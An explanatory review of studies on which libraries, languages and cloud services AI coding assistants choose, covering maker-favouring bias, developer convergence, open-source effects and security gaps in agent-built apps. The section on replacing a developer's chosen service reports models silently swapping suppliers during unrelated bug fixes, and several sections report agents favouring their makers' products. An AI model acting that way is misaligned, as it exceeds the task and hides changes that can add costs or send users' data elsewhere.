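*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Each model answered each of 525 small Python tasks three times. The researchers told the models to use an outside library but didn't name one.

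Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries in total, about as many as the reference solutions for these tasks, which use 34. Twist and colleagues, however, take the models' totals as a sign of too little variety, because Python has thousands of popular libraries.

There is stronger evidence that models overuse the libraries they choose most often. NumPy, a library for numerical calculation, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions don't use it. Some of those answers may have been good, since a task can have several reasonable solutions. The instruction to use a library could also have encouraged unnecessary imports, although the researchers found similar preferences when they varied the strictness of that instruction.

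The models also used older libraries more often than newer rivals. When asked for starter code for a web server, they used Flask, a framework from 2010, in 88% of answers and FastAPI, which came out in 2018 and was gaining followers much faster, in 9%.

To study language choice, the researchers gave the models small tasks that didn't specify a programming language. Each model used Python for 90–97% of them. To see whether this preference holds where Python is a poor fit, the researchers had each model write starter code 100 times for each of five projects that need speed or close control of the computer, such as a low-latency trading platform. Programmers usually write such software in C, C++ or Rust.

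Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, the source of the paper's widely quoted 58%. JavaScript was the most common in eight, and no model used Rust. With only five projects, a different selection could have changed the percentage a lot. One of the five was a graphical interface for several operating systems, which many programmers would happily write in JavaScript.

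### What models recommend and what they use

Twist and colleagues also asked each model to list the best languages or libraries for the same projects, in order. They then compared this ranking with how often each option appeared in the model's code. Their measure, Kendall's τ, looks at every pair of options. Leaving ties aside, it is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

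Suppose a model recommends C++, then Rust, then Python, but uses Rust most, C++ second and Python least. Two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ = (2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

For libraries, some models' recommendations agreed moderately with what they used in web scraping and distributed computing, with τ between about 0.4 and 0.7. For languages, the researchers found no significant correlation, but most models used only one to three languages per project, so a test was unlikely to detect one. A direct comparison is more informative. The language a model recommended most highly was the one it used most in only 7 of 40 cases. The models mostly wrote Python for these projects, although they had not ranked it highly.

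A likely reason is that advice and code are different kinds of text. An article about trading platforms may well recommend C++, while a large share of public starter code is in Python. A model can repeat the article's advice and then write Python, so asking a chatbot which technology is best is a poor way to predict what it will use.

### The products that Claude Code installs

Much of the evidence on current agents comes from Amplifying, which sells measurements of agents' choices to companies that make developer tools. It benefits when those choices look important, but it has published the prompts and raw answers from its main survey, so others can check the counts.

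For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) collected 2,430 responses from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on three Claude models. The requests covered 20 categories of tool and were as open as "i need a database, what should i use". The agent worked in four small starter projects, and the researchers reset the project after every request.

Claude Code made an identifiable main choice in 2,073 responses. In some categories, it nearly always chose the same product. GitHub Actions, which tests and releases code automatically, got 94% of the picks in its category, and the payment service Stripe got 91% in its own. Claude Code never picked Redux, a long-established library for managing data in web interfaces, although it mentioned the library 23 times.

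Claude Code asked a clarifying question instead of making a choice in only 136 of the 2,430 responses. Its choices depended on the project. For example, it always chose the hosting company Vercel for JavaScript websites, but mostly chose Railway for the Python website.

Newer models also chose newer tools, which differs from the pattern Twist and colleagues found. In the one JavaScript project that needed a database library, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma (2019) 79% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle (2022) every time. Each model gave only about 15 answers, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

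The counts are approximate because Claude Code itself read the responses and recorded the picks. A manual check of 50 found it about 85% accurate. When the same request was run three times with identical wording, all three runs produced the same tool 73% of the time.

### Writing a feature instead of adding a product

Claude Code chose to write the feature itself more often than it chose any single product. Custom code made up 252 of the 2,073 picks (12%) and appeared in 12 of the 20 categories. The comparison favours custom code, which can be picked in any category, whereas Stripe can be picked only for payments. Custom code was the most common choice in only three categories: feature flags (switches that turn a feature on for some users), authentication and, narrowly, real-time updates.

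The company later put the same requests to two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. According to Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, custom code made up 20.5% and 21.4% of their picks, compared with 11–14% for each of the three earlier models. The most common answers in some of the categories were:

| Category | Three earlier models | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
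| Automatic testing and release | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
| Databases | PostgreSQL, 58% | PostgreSQL, 53% |
| Error tracking and monitoring | Sentry, 63% | Sentry, 47% |
| Caching | Redis, 42% | Custom code, 57% |
| Authentication | Custom code, 48% | Custom code, 64% |
| Feature flags | Custom code, 69% | Custom code, 71% |

Caching, which means storing recent results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again, changed the most. When asked to "add caching" to a Python project, Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, a separate program that stores them. Fable 5 wrote a small cache inside the application, with the explanation that this suited a program running as a single process and that the developer could switch to Redis later. The explanation is sound. If the application later runs as several processes, each will keep its own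 copy of the results, and users may see different versions of the same data.

For about a third of its custom solutions (53 of 163), Fable named a product to switch to later. Sometimes it had a practical reason not to start with the product. In one case, it wrote its own login system because the Supabase service requires an account and keys that only a person can create.

The reason custom code has become more common is less clear. Amplifying attributes the rise to the newer generation of models, since Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 behave so similarly. But both come from Anthropic, so they may share much of their training. Changes to Claude Code's own software could also have contributed, because Amplifying tested the earlier models in February and Opus 4.8 in June.

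Like Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex often chooses custom code. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) gave both agents the same requests. Custom code made up 33% of Claude Code's choices and 28% of Codex's. The two agents had the same most common choice in seven of 12 categories, and in six of those seven it was custom code.

Writing custom code for a small feature avoids a dependency, a subscription and a new supplier with access to the project's data. But the developer has to maintain that code, and there are no other users to find its mistakes. Custom code can still rely on libraries. In the February survey, every authentication answer for the Python project counted as custom, even though the code used libraries to hash passwords and sign login tokens. Amplifying advises developers to take a second look at custom login code, and has separately tested agents'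 code against 33 attacks.

### Do models favour their makers' services?

Several AI companies also sell cloud services, and some have bought makers of developer tools. If their models favour those products, developers may become customers without comparing the alternatives.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, measured how unevenly seven older models spread their choices among providers. They used the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality:

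G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n × Σ xᵢ)

Here n is the number of providers and xᵢ is the number of answers that use provider i, with providers ordered from least to most used. G is 0 when the answers are split evenly. If there are ten providers and one gets 91 of 100 answers while the others get one each, G is 0.81. The median in the study was 0.80. In the most extreme case, 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's speech recognition programs used Google's service.

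A high Gini index may only reflect which service appears most often in public code. It isn't evidence that a model favours its maker's services, since DeepSeek has no obvious reason to promote Google.

Ong found two large gaps between Codex and Claude Code, each in favor of a product that the assistant's maker had bought. Codex made Statsig, a feature-flag product that OpenAI had bought, its first choice in 27% of answers, while Claude Code never did. Claude Code chose Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic had bought, in 63% of answers, compared with 13% for Codex. Ong cautions that these gaps don't prove deliberate steering.

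Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, but the training data for Opus 4.6, the model in that test, ends in August 2025. The model can't have learned from that data that Anthropic owned Bun. Later training or Claude Code's hidden instructions could have added a preference for Bun, or Anthropic may have bought a tool that its model already tended to choose.

*The Tools OpenAI Agreed to Buy* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) found no such gap for Ruff and uv, two popular Python tools that Claude Code and Codex chose at nearly the same rates. But OpenAI had only just announced the purchase, so this comparison can't show much about the effect of ownership.

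A third Amplifying study, *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), tested which company's language model coding agents recommend that developers build on. Claude Code recommended Anthropic in all 60 answers. The agents from two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, never put their own makers first when asked in English, but did so about half the time when asked in Chinese. Each model ran inside its maker's own software, so the preference could come from either the model or the instructions in that software.

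### VIBENCH

A fair test has to separate an assistant's preference for its maker's services from a preference for popular ones. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, built a benchmark called VIBENCH to do this. It has 20 scenarios, such as storing files, translating text or sending messages between programs, and several cloud companies offer comparable services for each.

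The researchers tested ten models affiliated with Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba, or Microsoft and OpenAI, which they treated as one group. As controls, they used three models with no known link to any of these companies: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast.

For each scenario s, they took the rate at which a model chose its maker's services and subtracted the rate at which the controls chose those same services:

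difference(s) = model's rate(s) − controls' rate(s)

They then averaged the differences over all scenarios, giving each scenario a weight w(s) equal to its share of the model's outputs:

bias = Σ w(s) × difference(s)

With the same number of outputs in every scenario, this is an ordinary average. If a program used services from two companies, each counted as half a choice. Here is an example with three scenarios and invented numbers for a model made by company X:

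| Scenario | Model chooses X | Controls choose X | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File storage | 50% | 30% | +20 |
| Translation | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| Messaging | 14% | 20% | −6 |
| Average | 45% | 37% | +8 |

The model chooses its maker's services 45% of the time, compared with 37% for unaffiliated models, so only the difference of 8 percentage points suggests favouritism.

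Catal and colleagues ran the test in two ways. In direct generation, the model wrote one piece of code in a single reply. In the agent version, it used tools to create a project of ten files, four of which matched the direct tasks. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Affiliation | Direct generation | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
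| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft/OpenAI | +0.5 (not significant) | +6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft/OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | Not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 (not significant) | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | Not tested |

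In direct generation, six of the ten models chose their makers' services significantly more often than the controls did, but two chose them significantly less often. The simple average over all ten was only about 3 points in the makers' favour. The agent results were much more consistent, with all seven models favouring their makers' services. Those seven models' average rose from about 5 points in direct generation to about 17 as agents.

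Working as an agent seems in itself to make some models choose their own company's services more often. Three of the models also wrote the whole ten-file project in a single reply, without tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose Google's services 43% of the time, compared with 79% as an agent, and Nova Pro chose Amazon's 23% of the time, compared with 70%. GPT-5.4 Mini's choices changed little.

The estimates depend on which models are used as controls, because the controls also choose some services more often than others. In direct generation, Mistral Large 3 chose Google's services 34% of the time and Grok-4.1 Fast only 19%. The direct-generation estimate for Gemini 2.5 Flash ranged from 13 to 28 percentage points depending on the controls, and the estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro changed sign.

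VIBENCH also can't show what causes the preferences. For example, a company may train its models on more of its own documentation, which would produce them without anyone intending it. Catal and colleagues say their results are not evidence of intent.

### How one choice spreads through a project

An agent's first choice can influence the rest of the project. Each VIBENCH project included four files whose tasks did not depend on the service used in the first file. In the messaging scenario, for instance, the first file sent a message between programs, while later files summarised results, checked text for unsafe content, translated it and stored records.

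When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, 90.3% of its choices in the four later files were also Google services. GPT-5.4 Mini, Nova Pro and IBM's Granite did the same with their own affiliated services in 79.3%, 66.1% and 14.3% of later choices, respectively. Granite's figure is based on seven projects.

Some of this is ordinary consistency, since any programmer might stay with one cloud company to avoid a second account and bill. Catal and colleagues therefore compared each model with control models that had started the same project with the same company's service. In these matched projects, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed with Google 91.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the controls. Of the five models they could compare this way, all except Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed with their makers' services significantly more often than the controls did.

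Three models also wrote the files one at a time, without knowing the later tasks. They still stayed with their makers' services 66–87% of the time, so planning the whole project in advance can't be the full explanation.

### Replacing a service that the developer had chosen

Assistants sometimes replace a technology the developer has already chosen. Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, a free library for speech recognition. The program was only missing some variables, but Gemini rewrote it to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service. GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly.

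Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases systematically by asking the models to do five kinds of task on existing code: fix a bug, translate the code into Java, add tests, add a feature or remove unused code. None of these requires a new provider. They counted how often the models replaced the original service with another company's, and found that models did this without telling the user. Extra instructions in the prompt reduced the replacements but didn't eliminate them.

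These were 2024 models, and the Gemini example is a single case. The problem is still worth checking for, because a developer who asked for a bug fix has little reason to suspect that the assistant switched suppliers. An unnoticed replacement could add costs, send users' data to another company or break an employer's rules.

### When a familiar default is a good one

Popular technologies tend to have good documentation and many users who have already run into the common problems. Twist and colleagues add that models often write more reliable code with established libraries, and that shared habits make programs easier to read and combine. A developer who has no preference may do better to accept an assistant's default than to spend an hour looking for an alternative.

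Current agents also adjust their defaults to the situation. When Ong and Vikati translated their questions into Chinese, the share of answers that included a product from China's domestic market rose from 2.7% to 49.3% for GLM-5.2 and from 1% to 23.9% for Claude. Some answers included a note that services such as Google Maps don't work properly in China.

The main harm is a tool that suits the project poorly, such as Python for a low-latency trading platform. This matters more when the choice is hard to reverse. Replacing a library that formats dates might take an afternoon, while moving a large application to another language or cloud company can take months. Agents make several of these hard-to-reverse choices at the start of a project, when the developer may know least about what it will need. VIBENCH did not measure the cost of leaving a provider, so nobody can yet quantify this harm.

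Strong defaults could also make it harder for new tools to gain users. Popular tools appear in more public code, which trains the next models to suggest them. The switch from Prisma to Drizzle shows that this cycle doesn't always protect older products. But Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle every time, so one default replaced another without adding variety. The effect on real projects depends on whether developers keep what the agent picks.

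Giving an agent a list of acceptable options only partly reduces its preference for its maker's services. In VIBENCH's agent tests, a list of alternatives cut Nova Pro's preference for Amazon from 51 points to about 11, but left Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for Google at 39. In tests on a few of the models, agents chose their maker's service 67% of the time when it came first on the list and 30% when it came last. When the list omitted that service, agents chose it less than 1% of the time.

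## Do developers' own designs change to match the suggestions?

An assistant's tendency to suggest certain tools causes drift only if developers follow its suggestions. They seem to do so for small details, such as variable names, and Python projects may have come to rely slightly more on the most popular packages after Copilot arrived. There is hardly any evidence either way for larger decisions, such as a program's architecture.

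### Experiments with programmers and designers

A direct test would be to give developers an open-ended task, randomly vary which framework the assistant proposes, and record which one they choose. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

The closest experiment is in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026). Twenty students each solved two Python problems with GitHub Copilot and two others without any outside help. In each condition, one problem asked for an algorithm that stayed within a time or memory limit, and the other asked for the design of an application or feature. To compare solutions to the same problem, the researchers used a model that turns each program into a list of numbers, with similar approaches getting similar numbers, and measured the distances between the lists.

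On the algorithm problems, the average distance was 44.9% smaller with Copilot (p = 0.005). On the design problems, it was 15% larger, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). Saghi and colleagues suggest that a small algorithm problem has few reasonable solutions and that Copilot steers people to the best-known ones.

That is plausible, but the algorithm result rests on only two problems, because the other two had too few solutions to compare. The students without Copilot also couldn't look anything up. Of their 40 solutions, 21 did not run, and some were only outlines in plain English. This mixture may have made their solutions look more varied than their ideas were.

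Research on design fixation, people's tendency to stay close to the first example they see, mostly concerns visual design. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) cites an experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues in which AI suggestions increased fixation and made people's ideas less varied and less original. But *Inkspire* (2025), which reviews such experiments, calls their results contradictory.

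*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) studied 73 people who each used the same AI tool to build something for a different design problem. They produced only about a dozen distinct designs, despite explicit instructions to avoid a generic AI look, and still felt the work was their own. The study did not test what caused the similarity, and programs that look alike can have different architectures.

### Can suggestions change what people believe?

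An experiment on opinion writing suggests that an assistant can influence people's views as well as their text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone, while the others had an assistant that the researchers had secretly set up to argue for or against social media.

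People who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant shifted opinions the other way.

The effect also appeared in posts by people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences, so haste doesn't fully explain it. Most people didn't notice the slant. Only 30% of those whose own view the suggestions contradicted said the suggestions were unbalanced, as did only 10% of those whose view they matched.

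A developer who sees the same framework in every suggestion might likewise come to regard it as the natural choice. The assistant in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment was extremely one-sided, but so are some coding defaults, such as Claude Code's choice of Stripe for payments. The analogy is weaker in another respect, because a poor framework eventually causes problems that a developer can see, such as failed tests, while an opinion about social media does not. Jakesch and colleagues also surveyed people soon after they had finished writing, so the shift in their opinions may not have lasted.

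### Convergence in the details

The best evidence that developers' finished work has become more alike comes from Kaggle, a website where people compete to write the best prediction program for the same data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analysed 61,565 submissions to 285 competitions between 2019 and mid-2026.

One measure was the random seed, a starting number that makes a program's random steps repeatable. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 was about 42% when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and 91.9% in May 2026. The share had been rising by 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and rose by about 1.2 points a month afterwards. (Burtch's text gives the later rate as 0.92, but the results table shows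 that this is the increase in the rate.)

The wording of the code also became more alike, especially variable names and the routines for loading and plotting data. The choice of machine-learning algorithms did not converge, and neither did the overall approach, which Burtch measured with the same kind of model as Saghi and colleagues. Burtch's explanation is that people tell the assistant which algorithm they want but let it pick the seed, so only the choices they leave open converge.

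The pattern was the same among people who had competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners probably doesn't explain the change in trend. Submissions with AI-sounding comments were also more likely to use 42, even compared with others by the same person or in the same competition. AI therefore probably caused much of the convergence in details.

The finding that approaches stayed varied is less certain, because competitions with more AI-sounding comments had slightly more similar approaches. Kaggle also rewards people for doing something their rivals haven't thought of, an incentive that a company building a login page doesn't have.

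*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent rise in similarity between functions in 50 long-lived open-source projects from 2021 to 2026. Functions became less alike in the Java projects, and their similarity did not change significantly in the Python projects. But the researchers compared functions within each project. If developers' designs were drifting toward the assistants' suggestions, different projects would become more alike, which this measure could not detect.

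### Did Copilot help the most popular packages?

*Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026) examined whether Copilot concentrated demand on popular packages. Copilot fully supported Python but not R, a language popular in statistics. In October 2021, Copilot became available in more code editors, and the number of people with access rose from under 5,000 to about 100,000 within a month. Over 36 months, Batikas tracked 1,351 packages that exist in both languages and compared the changes in Python with those in R.

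One of the measures was entropy, which describes how evenly projects spread their dependencies across packages:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is package i's share of all dependencies. Raising e to the power of H gives the "effective" number of packages, meaning how many equally popular ones would produce the same spread. Entropy in Python fell by 0.030 relative to R, so from a starting point of 961 effective packages, the loss was:

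961 × (1 − e^(−0.030)) ≈ 28

This is a fall of about 3%. Only the quarter of packages that already had the most dependents gained significantly more new ones, about one extra every four or five months. Downloads rose across more of the packages, which suggests that developers tried a broader range than they built on.

Several checks support a causal reading. Batikas found no effect when pretending that Copilot had arrived a year earlier, and found a similar effect when comparing Rust with Haskell. Models like Copilot's suggested the packages that others build on most 2.33 times as often as other packages. The models also suggested such packages more often in R, but such packages gained only in Python, where people could use Copilot.

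Some doubt remains because a hundred thousand people were a small share of the world's Python programmers, which makes an effect on the whole market surprising, at least in the first months. Python was also central to the machine learning boom, which may itself have drawn its users to the same few packages. The second comparison has a similar weakness, because Rust was growing much faster than Haskell.

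Batikas calls the estimate a lower bound because coding agents can add dependencies without a person typing them. But current agents also write more features themselves instead of adding a package, so the effect could have grown or shrunk.

Without a comparison group, researchers can easily mistake trends that began earlier for effects of AI. *The Dynamics of Innovation in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) found that programmers' posts contained fewer and fewer new libraries in every language it covered, and that a few libraries accounted for most use. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that packages first published after ChatGPT launched had 13 releases in their first year, compared with six for those from 2014, but the figure had already reached ten by 2019.

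### New libraries and unfamiliar languages

No study appears to have measured directly whether developers now take longer to adopt newly released libraries, but there is some evidence that people who use AI try more libraries. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and compared the same developers at different times. They estimated that developers used 2.2% more new libraries and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries when AI wrote about 30% of their functions. Corvinus University, reporting the version later published in *Science*, puts the increase in new combinations at 2.7% and says the effect appears mainly among experienced developers.

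Comparing developers with themselves rules out fixed differences between people, such as talent, but not a change of project, which could lead someone to use both more AI and more new libraries. Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not ideal for establishing causes.

Their result is compatible with library use becoming more concentrated. Suppose ten developers each use one library, all different, and an assistant leads each of them to add NumPy. Each developer now uses two libraries instead of one, but NumPy's share of all use has risen from zero to half.

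Developers also work in more languages once they start using agents. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, compared developers who had started using Claude Code with those who would start later, in a sample of 5,346 developers on GitHub. Developers had worked in an average of 0.9 languages before, and in the month of first use they worked in 2.5 more than expected. About two-thirds of the increase remained after the researchers excluded all changes that Claude had co-written.

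This doesn't look like a general shift to Python. But a developer may install Claude Code because a new project needs an unfamiliar language, so Quispe and Xu describe the result as an association. A count of languages also can't show whether the developer or the agent chose them.

### Effects on open-source projects

Assistants could also affect which packages developers can choose from. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024) estimates that Copilot increased the number of new releases of Python packages by about 10% compared with matched packages. The number of changes that added no new function rose by 49%, compared with 20% for changes that added one. Copilot may therefore have helped people maintain existing packages more than extend them, which would favour established packages.

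Agents could also reduce the rewards for maintaining packages. Many maintainers earn money or reputation when people read their documentation, report bugs or ask questions. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model in which agents use packages on people's behalf and reduce that contact. In this model, if maintainers earn only from direct contact, widespread use of agents leads to fewer and worse packages, even though each package is easier to use.

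The main example is Tailwind, a popular tool for styling websites. Its creator reported that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, while downloads kept rising. This shows the mechanism is possible, but Tailwind is one company, and the wider decline is a prediction of the model.

So far, the supply of new packages seems to be growing. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found that the Python, Rust and Ruby package registries grew faster after coding agents arrived in early 2025. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, and many of the new packages may have no users.

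There is also no clear evidence that success now goes more reliably to the same people. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, estimated how much of a package author's success comes from a lasting personal advantage. After adjusting for the effect of longer careers, they found that the weight of this advantage had changed by 0.03 since ChatGPT's release, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.23. That interval includes substantial changes in either direction.

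### How much do developers leave to agents?

If choices converge mainly when developers leave them open, convergence depends largely on how much developers delegate. The largest source on this, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) by Hitzig and colleagues, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A Claude model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which language to use.

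These figures don't show how often people let the agent choose a framework or library, because that choice could count as either planning or execution. The list may also leave out decisions that nobody mentioned. Anthropic excluded sessions with no person taking part, in which agents presumably decide more.

In surveys and interviews, many developers say they make the larger decisions themselves. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), 13 respondents considered agents suitable for high-level planning and 23 did not. Participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents only small, well-defined tasks when working on important company software. These habits may be changing. According to *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a large majority of agent users tend to hand over more work as they gain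 experience.

### The feedback loop

The main argument that drift grows over time is that it reinforces itself. Models suggest well-established libraries more often, developers accept the suggestions, and the resulting code becomes training data for later models, which then suggest the same libraries even more often. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) adds that models write working code more often in mainstream languages and frameworks. Even a developer who prefers a niche tool therefore has a practical reason to give it up.

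How far the loop goes depends on delegation. Suppose that 60% of developers prefer library A, and that they leave a share d of their choices to an assistant trained on the previous generation's code. The assistant exaggerates A's current share s in the same way as a temperature of 0.5:

next share = (1 − d) × 0.6 + d × s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

A's share starts at 60% and settles at about 63% if developers delegate 20% of choices, 75% if they delegate 50%, and about 96% if they delegate 90%. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes developers' own preferences stay the same. If their preferences shifted to match the code around them, A's share would keep rising towards 100% at any level of delegation.

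Nobody has observed the whole loop in real projects, from a model's suggestions to developers' code and back to later models. The last link is especially uncertain because companies select their training data and train models further after the first stage. Batikas found that the packages a model suggested were the ones that gained users, but that a package's raw frequency in the training data predicted nothing. Writing more code that uses a library may therefore not be enough to make later models suggest it.

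Developers can also break the loop by naming the tool they want. People who know a project well seem more likely to give this kind of guidance. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), participants who had recently made more than ten changes to a project gave the agent expert knowledge in 70% of their requests for code changes, compared with 48% for other participants.

An existing codebase has a similar effect, since an agent adding a feature usually has to work with the framework already there. This keeps new defaults from replacing older choices, but it also preserves any default that an agent set at the start of the project.

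A new model can change an assistant's default choice, as when Claude Code switched from Prisma to Drizzle. Developers also use different models for different work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 27% of developers usually kept their tool's default model. Using several models could make developers' choices more varied if the models suggest different options, but Claude Code and Codex often make the same first choice.

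An agent that can search the web can read the documentation of a library released after its training, which makes the library easier to use once someone has suggested it. But the agent may never look for the library if it already has a familiar answer, and nobody seems to have measured how often agents find and choose new libraries this way.

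## When does a choice of framework or package become a security problem?

The technologies an agent picks at the start of a project can determine how secure an application is before anyone writes a line of faulty code. A framework, the ready-made structure on which developers build an application, provides some protections and leaves others to the developers. A package adds code written by strangers, and its version determines which known flaws come with it. These choices become a security problem when they leave a gap that nobody realizes they have to fill.

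### The same application on two frameworks

In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had each coding agent build the same web application three times on FastAPI, a Python framework, and three times on Next.js, a JavaScript one, for 12 sessions in total. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.6 and Codex on GPT-5.4, both of which now have successors.

The researchers made six requests in sequence, for a login system, file uploads, search, admin pages, signed messages from an outside service, and settings for public release. The requests described what the application should do but did not specify most of the security methods. The researchers then ran 33 automated tests against each finished application. Twenty-five checked a stated requirement, such as rejecting a file called "test.exe", and the other eight checked for protections the requests had not mentioned.

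The agents passed the following shares of the 25 tests:

| Agent | FastAPI, three runs | Next.js, three runs | Next.js average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 96%, 96%, 96% | 60%, 92%, 68% | 73% |
| Codex | 92%, 92%, 92% | 56%, 88%, 80% | 75% |

The framework mattered much more than the agent. No Next.js session scored higher than the worst FastAPI session. Ong and Vikati put the gap between the frameworks at 23 percentage points, but that figure is for Claude Code only. The gap for Codex was 17 points.

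They trace about half of the gap to six tests of protections that FastAPI and its companion libraries largely provide. One of these is cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), in which a server lists the other websites that may read its responses and browsers block the rest. FastAPI has a component that needs only the list. Next.js has no equivalent, so both agents wrote their own code, and both got it wrong at least some of the time. The agents also had to write their own upload handling in Next.js, and Claude Code's version accepted .exe files in two of three sessions.

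The other half of the gap came from weaker code that the agents wrote themselves. For instance, access to the admin pages worked properly in some Next.js runs but not in others.

A framework's defaults can also expose an application. FastAPI automatically publishes a list of every address the application responds to and the input each one accepts. This list helps developers during testing, but it also shows attackers what they can target. Both agents left it enabled when they prepared the application for public release.

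Three runs per combination are too few to rank the agents, especially since Claude Code's scores on Next.js ranged from 60% to 92%. The consistent four-point difference on FastAPI is also weak evidence, because it comes from a password test that Codex's method should pass, according to the study's description.

The difference between the frameworks is clearer, but its cause is less certain than it appears from the scores. The two projects also used different programming languages. All six Next.js applications failed the study's functionality check, so broken features may have caused some of the security test failures. Later requests built on earlier code, so one early mistake could cause several failures. Other frameworks, such as Django or Rails, have different defaults and might produce different results.

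### Protections that nobody requested

The eight tests for unrequested protections gave nearly the same results for both agents:

| Protection | Sessions that had it |
|---|---|
| Blocks path traversal | 12 of 12 |
| Doesn't reveal which email addresses have accounts | 12 of 12 |
| Handles negative page numbers safely | 12 of 12 |
| Rejects very weak passwords | 3 of 12 |
| Limits repeated failed logins | 0 of 12 |
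| Sends each of three security headers | 0 of 12 |

Security headers are short instructions that a server sends to the browser along with a page. One of them, X-Frame-Options, tells the browser not to display the page inside another website, where an attacker could trick visitors into clicking buttons they can't see. Adding such a header takes about one line of code, so difficulty doesn't explain why it was missing.

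These are omissions, like the missing login limit in the "let users log in" example. A separate server can supply both protections, but only if someone knows the application lacks them. Twelve sessions are also too few to rule out that agents add a login limit in about a fifth of such projects.

Ong and Vikati ran two static analysis tools, Bandit and Semgrep, and two scanners that look for packages with known vulnerabilities. None of the four reported anything in any session, even when the upload page accepted .exe files.

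### Why a missing access check is hard to find

Scanners do worst on access control, the rules about who may see or change what. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) notes that failures of these rules have topped the OWASP list since 2021.

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) uses two flaws in one invoicing program to explain the difficulty. Both are in functions that only logged-in users can reach. One function is open to SQL injection, which is a mistake in any program, so a scanner can use a general rule to detect it.

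The other function returns the invoice whose number appears in the web address. A customer who changes the number can read someone else's invoice. The fix is to request an invoice from the database that both has this number and belongs to the customer's account. But no general rule could describe the mistake in the original code, because the same code would be correct in a program where colleagues share all invoices.

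A reviewer therefore has to know what the program's owner intended and confirm that no other part of the program already makes the check. That takes a lot of reading, because the applications that Duarte and colleagues studied had a median of 220 routes, the addresses at which a program accepts requests.

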